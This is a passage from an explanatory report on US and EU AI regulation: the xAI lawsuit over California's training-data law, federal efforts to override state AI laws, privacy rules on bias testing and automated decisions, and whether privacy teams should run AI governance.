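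In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He found that xAI had the right to sue, because the state had not ruled out enforcing the law against it. But he found the trade-secret claim too abstract, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported that Bernal criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. On free speech, he treated the summaries as commercial speech, which the government can regulate more easily than political or artistic speech.

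xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the brief that this free-speech organisation filed in the case, arguing that transparency laws help users make informed decisions. At the hearing on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and developers must still comply.

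The difference between "detailed information" and a "high-level summary" therefore matters more than it might have seemed in 2025. If the law required as much detail as Goodwin's wording suggests, xAI would have a stronger claim that it exposes trade secrets. California's defence depends partly on the law requiring less.

### The executive order of December 2025

The federal effort against state AI laws continued after the moratorium failed. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. In the order, he also told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and to deny the states that had them some broadband money, much as Cruz had proposed. He asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state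 laws, possibly including AB 2013.

An executive order cannot override state law by itself. Gibson Dunn expected the order to have little immediate effect, because no federal statute clearly overrode the main state AI laws and the communications regulator probably had no authority over AI companies. The firm advised businesses to keep complying with state law, as Goodwin had in July.

The results by mid-2026 were modest. The Justice Department created the task force, but Commerce missed its 11 March 2026 deadline for the list of state laws. In April the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reported that Colorado then agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court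 ruled on the company's request to block it. Federal pressure may thus have helped one company win a temporary reprieve without a court ruling that the law was invalid.

States continued to legislate. In June, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reported that states had introduced more AI bills than in 2025 and that the White House had given no sign of withholding money. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records that California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws on the most advanced AI models by October.

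### The bills before Congress in December 2026

Congress has also moved away from a broad ban. Earlier in 2026, the draft Great American AI Act proposed a three-year override limited to state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In July, Obernolte and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, intended to replace differing state rules with national standards for advanced AI. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had co-sponsored the bill, has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

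*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three main bills on 4 December, including the revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in force.

| Bill | Main approach | Who tests the models |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft | Binding safety standards, and liability for harm that models do to third parties | Government evaluators inside AI companies |
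| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Approval before a company releases an advanced model | Independent organisations |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, from Trahan | No binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |

None of these bills is law, and each would need the signature of a president whose administration has urged Congress to override state rules. Even so, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts a sharp rise in state and federal AI legislation after the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections.

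Goodwin's July 2025 advice to prepare for state laws has therefore proved sound. A company that scaled back its preparations, as the May alert had suggested some might consider, could have missed the AB 2013 deadline seven months later. The advice to watch Congress needs updating, because in 2025 Congress might have relieved companies of state duties, but the bills of December 2026 would add federal duties to the state ones. For now, companies hoping to escape a state AI law have more reason to watch the courts, especially the Ninth Circuit's decision on AB 2013.

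## Privacy law, AI rules and who should do AI governance

In his January 2023 column for the IAPP, Tene predicted that businesses would "charge privacy leaders with handling AI systems' auditing and impact assessments" that year. He pointed to state rules on algorithmic decisions and New York City's requirement that hiring software be audited for bias.

This was a forecast, not an argument that privacy staff were the best people for the work. According to a 2025 IAPP column by Kris Klein, who leads the IAPP in Canada, Tene wrote a LinkedIn post "a few years ago" suggesting that AI and privacy should perhaps mix less than people such as J. Trevor Hughes, the IAPP's president, wanted. Klein, a friend of Tene's, took the post as at least partly a provocation, and replied that by 2025 the fields had plainly become intertwined.

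Klein gives neither the post's exact wording nor Tene's reasons, so the post is weak evidence of what Tene believes. It is also consistent with the column, since he could expect companies to give AI work to the privacy office and still think that a mistake. Klein's reply shows that the prediction came true, but not that the arrangement is good.

### Biometric privacy and bias testing

In his column, Tene identifies a conflict between biometric privacy laws and AI frameworks. The privacy laws push companies to hold less data about faces and fingerprints, but under the AI frameworks companies are expected to reduce bias, and testing for bias may require more data.

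Suppose a vendor sells face-recognition locks for office doors, and its software wrongly rejects 1% of white men and 3% of Black women. In a test with 50 people from each group, the vendor would expect zero or one error among the men and one or two among the women, a difference that could easily be chance. With 2,000 from each group, it would expect 20 errors and 60, and the gap would be clear. The vendor therefore needs many more faces to test for bias. It also has to record each person's race and sex, which it otherwise wouldn't need for a door lock, and it will want to keep the data to repeat the test after each software update.

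Handling face scans is risky under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act. Tene called it the privacy law companies fear most, because individuals can sue under it. A company needs written consent before it collects a face scan. It must destroy the scan once the scan has served its purpose, or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. Damages for negligence are $1,000, so 2,000 scans without valid consent could cost a vendor $2 million.

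The risk was greater before August 2024, when Illinois changed the law to allow only one recovery per person. Goodwin's *Data Privacy Day 2024* (2024), a post with no named author, described an earlier Illinois Supreme Court ruling that exposed the hamburger chain White Castle to damages of up to $17 billion because each scan counted as a separate violation.

Not testing carries risks too. The same post describes the Federal Trade Commission's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The commission barred the company from using face recognition in its stores for five years, alleging that it had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent harm from inaccuracy and bias.

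The lock vendor can satisfy both sets of rules by testing on volunteers who consent in writing. The conflict is harder to avoid if the vendor wants to test on its customers' own staff, whose ages, cameras and lighting may differ from the volunteers'. Tene and Oleson later proposed exempting an on-device design from biometric laws. That design would make such testing even harder, because the vendor never receives the faces and so cannot easily tell whom its software rejects.

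Tene's column describes a similar problem with children's privacy. California's design code for online services expects companies to estimate users' ages, which could mean scanning their faces. Goodwin made the same point a year later about age checks in general.

### What the AI Act allows

The GDPR bans the use of sensitive data, including racial origin and biometric data that identifies a person, unless one of its listed exceptions applies. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, added an exception that let providers of high-risk systems use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

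Before using sensitive data to correct bias, the provider must establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must secure the sensitive data, limit its reuse, control who sees it and keep it from other parties. It must record why it needed the data, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Deleting the data makes it harder to repeat a test on the same faces after an update. The ban on sharing may complicate audits by outside firms, which New York City requires for hiring tools.

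Article 10(5) probably did not help the door-lock vendor, because the Act's high-risk list covers remote identification, such as a camera that picks people out of a crowd, but not software that only confirms that people are who they claim to be. The maker of such a camera therefore had express permission to test for racial bias, but the door-lock vendor, whose product is less intrusive, did not.

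The Digital Omnibus largely closed this gap. It moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to AI that is not high-risk. The European Commission had also proposed replacing "strictly necessary" with the looser "necessary", but the Council and the Parliament kept the stricter test. The rest of the GDPR still applies, so the vendor also needs an ordinary legal ground for using the data.

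Slides from the IAPP's *AI Act and GDPR Interplay* list bias detection, risk assessment and automated decisions among the areas where the two laws overlap. They also mention joint guidelines from the European Commission and the European Data Protection Board. Illinois has no exception for bias testing comparable to the EU's.

### Automated decisions in Europe and California

Privacy law also regulates AI directly when software makes decisions about people. Article 22 of the GDPR covers fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. A company may make them only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person state their case, contest the decision and have a human review it.

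Having a person sign off on a decision does not always avoid these rules. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score from the German agency SCHUFA could itself be an automated decision if lenders relied on it heavily. The scores that the American bank gives its European staff could also count as automated decisions if managers almost always follow them when setting bonuses.

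In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22, in a bill separate from the AI Act amendments. The new wording would make clear that a company can rely on the contract ground even if a human could have made the decision.

In a January 2024 post, Goodwin put AI governance first among ten privacy topics for the year. It predicted that the rules on automated decisions in state privacy laws would affect how companies use AI, and singled out California's draft rules. California's final rules, which the failed federal moratorium might have blocked, took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses that already use automated decision-making software for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

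California's final rules are narrower than the draft Goodwin was watching, which also covered software that helped a person decide. They cover technology that fully or substantially replaces people in making significant decisions, which are those about lending and other financial services, housing, education, healthcare, and employment or pay. The rules don't apply to a company if a person understands the software's output, considers it along with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision.

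If the bank let the software set bonuses in California, these rules would require it to notify staff before using the tool, explain on request how the tool reached a result, and let staff opt out. The state's privacy law has covered employees' data since January 2023, which Tene's column called a first for a US information privacy law.

The bank could refuse opt-outs if staff could appeal to a person with power to overturn the decision. It could also refuse them if it used the tool only to set pay or assign work, and the tool worked as intended and did not unlawfully discriminate. To rely on the second exception with confidence, the bank would need evidence about bias, and might have to collect data on its employees' race to get it.

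California also requires a risk assessment before a company uses software for these decisions or trains face-recognition technology on people's data. Companies have until the end of 2027 to assess uses that began before the rules took effect. The law now partly supports Tene's forecast, because a privacy regulator enforces the duty to assess these uses of AI. Privacy law may soon also matter for AI agents, newer systems that can carry out tasks on their own. On 30 November 2026 the IAPP's *News* page listed an analysis whose title predicts that privacy law, rather than AI law, will govern them.

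### The case for privacy teams

Supporters of giving AI governance to privacy teams argue that much of the work is already familiar to them. Azelya Tanriverdi, director of data privacy at Fitch Ratings, wrote for the IAPP that most of it is clarifying who is accountable, why a company uses data and how people might be harmed. Privacy staff already ask these questions about software they could not build themselves. In *How AI Relates to Privacy* (Solove, 2026), the consultant Amy Worley says privacy staff have a "unique skill set" in mapping how data move through an organisation.

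IBM, for example, built on that experience by extending its privacy office's system for tracking privacy impact assessments and GDPR compliance to cover AI. It then renamed the office the Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology, according to the IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*. But the office also needed technical specialists, and IBM set up a separate ethics board to decide policy.

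Hughes made the case for privacy staff when the IAPP opened its AI Governance Center in May 2023. He told Tech Brew (*Big Tech execs to advise on ‘upskilling’ for AI governance*) that they had "massively transferable skills", but would have to learn about algorithmic bias and discrimination testing. He also named content moderation and intellectual property as issues. Privacy training prepares people less well for this work. A privacy lawyer can require a bias test, but may not know which measure of fairness suits a hiring tool or whether the sample is large enough.

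Other privacy leaders want to share the work more widely. Andrews (2024) reports in *IAPP P.S.R. 2024* that Keith Enright, who had just left as Google's chief privacy officer, told an IAPP conference that AI "isn't just a logical successor" to privacy. At the same conference, Harvey Jang of Cisco favoured groups with varied professional backgrounds, and Nubiaa Shabaka of Adobe could not imagine one core group being responsible for everything.

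In *When AI governance lands on privacy's desk*, Teresa Troester-Falk, who founded the privacy company BlueSky PrivacyStack, sorts AI governance work into tasks that privacy staff should keep, learn, hand to another team or buy from outside. For example, they can keep their process for handling deletion requests, but must learn to ask what deletion means when a vendor has already trained a model on the person's data. They can require bias tests, but data scientists should choose the measures and run the tests. Security teams should test whether attackers can manipulate a model.

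Troester-Falk warns that privacy offices often take on technical work because nobody else has claimed it, and that this can weaken the offices over time. The risk is greater if they are shrinking. A survey by ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT audit and security that sells its own certificates, found that the median privacy team had shrunk from eight people to five in a year. In the survey, 53% of respondents saw skills gaps among privacy professionals, most often in technical expertise.

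Troester-Falk's division of labour is more convincing than giving one department the whole job, and even Tanriverdi accepts that someone else may have to check for bias. Tene's later remarks also fit this division. He said on the DataGrail panel that all lawyers are now AI lawyers, and pointed to colleagues in other fields who do AI work. He also called the inaccuracy of AI models a fundamental problem, but not a privacy one. It is unclear whether these were his reasons for the LinkedIn post.

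### What the IAPP's surveys measured

The IAPP has published most of the figures on who does AI governance. Its *Privacy Governance Report 2024* (2024) contains its best-known finding, that more than 80% of privacy teams have taken on work beyond privacy. The IAPP invited its members worldwide to take a 78-question survey in April and May 2024, and more than 670 people in 45 countries responded.

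The survey question was, "Has your privacy function acquired additional responsibility?" Respondents could answer yes because of any of 12 areas, including cybersecurity, consumer protection and competition law, so the 80% figure does not measure AI work. Several other figures from the survey do measure it, and they are lower.

| Result | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 80% | Respondents whose privacy function had taken on at least one extra area |
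| 68% | Respondents with extra duties who had taken on AI governance |
| 55% | All respondents who worked in a function with AI governance duties |
| 57% | Respondents who said privacy had, or would have, additional AI governance duties |
| 22% | Respondents who said privacy had primary responsibility for AI governance |

Andrews reported that more than 80% of privacy teams worked on AI and cybersecurity. Troester-Falk writes that 68% of privacy professionals have taken on AI governance, and attributes the figure to a later IAPP salary survey. If the 68% comes from the 2024 survey instead, it covers only respondents with extra duties, and the share of all respondents is 55%.

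The 22% comes from the IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report*, published in April 2025 (Treasury & Risk, 2025). It uses the same 2024 survey as the earlier report, so it is not independent confirmation. Legal and compliance teams also led at 22% of organisations, IT at 17% and data governance at 10%. Even among members of a privacy association, privacy teams usually did not lead the work. The 57% includes duties that respondents only expected to have, according to the question in the IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report Infographic 2025* (2025).

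The IAPP's report nevertheless recommends privacy teams, along with ethics and compliance teams, to lead AI governance. Where privacy led, 67% of respondents were confident their organisation could comply with the AI Act, compared with 52% overall and 36% where IT led. These figures only weakly support the recommendation, because the Act had not entered into force when respondents answered and many were probably rating their own departments. Company size may also explain part of the pattern, since confidence tended to be higher at larger companies, and companies where ethics and compliance led had many more employees than average.

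The survey is better evidence that companies were adding AI governance to existing jobs. Although 77% of respondents said their organisation was working on AI governance, only 8% said it was recruiting an AI governance professional. Of 671 respondents, 10 expected to need no additional people for this work in the next year.

The sample also limits what the figures show about companies in general. The respondents were volunteers, roughly 1% of the IAPP's members, and about two-thirds worked for organisations headquartered in North America. Several could have worked for the same company, so 80% of respondents does not necessarily mean 80% of teams.

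The IAPP also has a financial interest in the subject. It added AI governance to its mission in 2024, according to its *Is the privacy pro role dead?*, and it advertises training for its AI Governance Professional certificate. It wrote the 2025 report with Credo AI, a company that sells AI governance software, and included a testimonial from a certificate holder who said the qualification stood out in recruitment. This interest doesn't make the report's numbers false, and some of them don't help the IAPP sell training or certificates. Only 13% of respondents listed a lack of professional training or certification among their organisation's difficulties.

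A later survey suggests that privacy staff have a financial reason to take on AI work. For the *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26*, Kanthasamy and Jones (2025) surveyed more than 1,600 people in over 60 countries. Median pay was $169,700 for those who worked in both privacy and AI governance, and $123,000 for those who worked only in privacy. Seniority could explain some of the difference. At least 77% of respondents held an IAPP certificate, so this sample too consisted largely of the association's own customers.

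The IAPP repeated its governance survey in 2025 and received more than 600 responses. *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025* (Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde, 2025) presents the results but is available only to members. For *Navigate* (2026), the IAPP asked nearly 600 leaders to choose their top three digital risks from a list of 22. The ranking shows which risks worry them, not which department handles AI.

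In its invitation to the 2026 survey, *Digital governance in 2026* (2026), the IAPP told potential respondents that the barriers between privacy, AI and related fields had "effectively collapsed". This wording may attract people who already agree, which would make later figures on combined roles harder to interpret.

### What Tene teaches

Tene has helped train people for these combined roles. He was one of four lawyers listed for a full-day workshop on the AI Act in Boston on 17 September 2025, with his law partner Gabe Maldoff, Miriam Ballhausen of Bird & Bird and Alexei Klestoff of ZwillGen. According to the outline in the IAPP's *EU AI Act Comprehensive* (2025), the workshop would break the law into "actionable sections" and give participants tools they could use immediately.

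Tene probably did not write that outline. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (WSGR) used almost the same description in *IAPP AI Governance Global Europe 2025* (2025) for a Dublin workshop four months earlier, which had three different teachers. Tene's remarks on the DataGrail panel a month after Boston better show how he approaches the Act. He would first ask whether the Act applies to the company and whether the product is an AI system at all, then turn to risk level and role, as Goodwin's method does. He added that most companies are both providers and deployers to some extent.

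His session on 30 March 2026 was closer to everyday privacy work. The IAPP's *The Essential AI Vendor Management Playbook* (2026) describes a one-hour discussion of how to assess and buy AI tools, covering data use, regulation, technical issues and contract terms. Participants were to learn which contract terms matter, how to investigate a vendor, and which questions to answer and document before building AI into a product or workflow. The other speakers were in-house privacy chiefs, including those of The New York Times Company and TelevisaUnivision. The slides on the IAPP's website contain only headings, so they do not show what Tene advised.

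The session was part of a wider change at the IAPP's main conference. Ashley Casovan, who runs the AI Governance Center, wrote in *Notes from the AI Governance Center* (Casovan, 2026) that AI no longer seemed like an addition to a privacy event. In sessions on vendor contracts and risk assessments, Casovan heard advice to work across teams and bring in the right experts at the right time. Vendor management suits that approach because privacy staff already review suppliers' contracts and can ask engineers to judge the suppliers' answers about the model.
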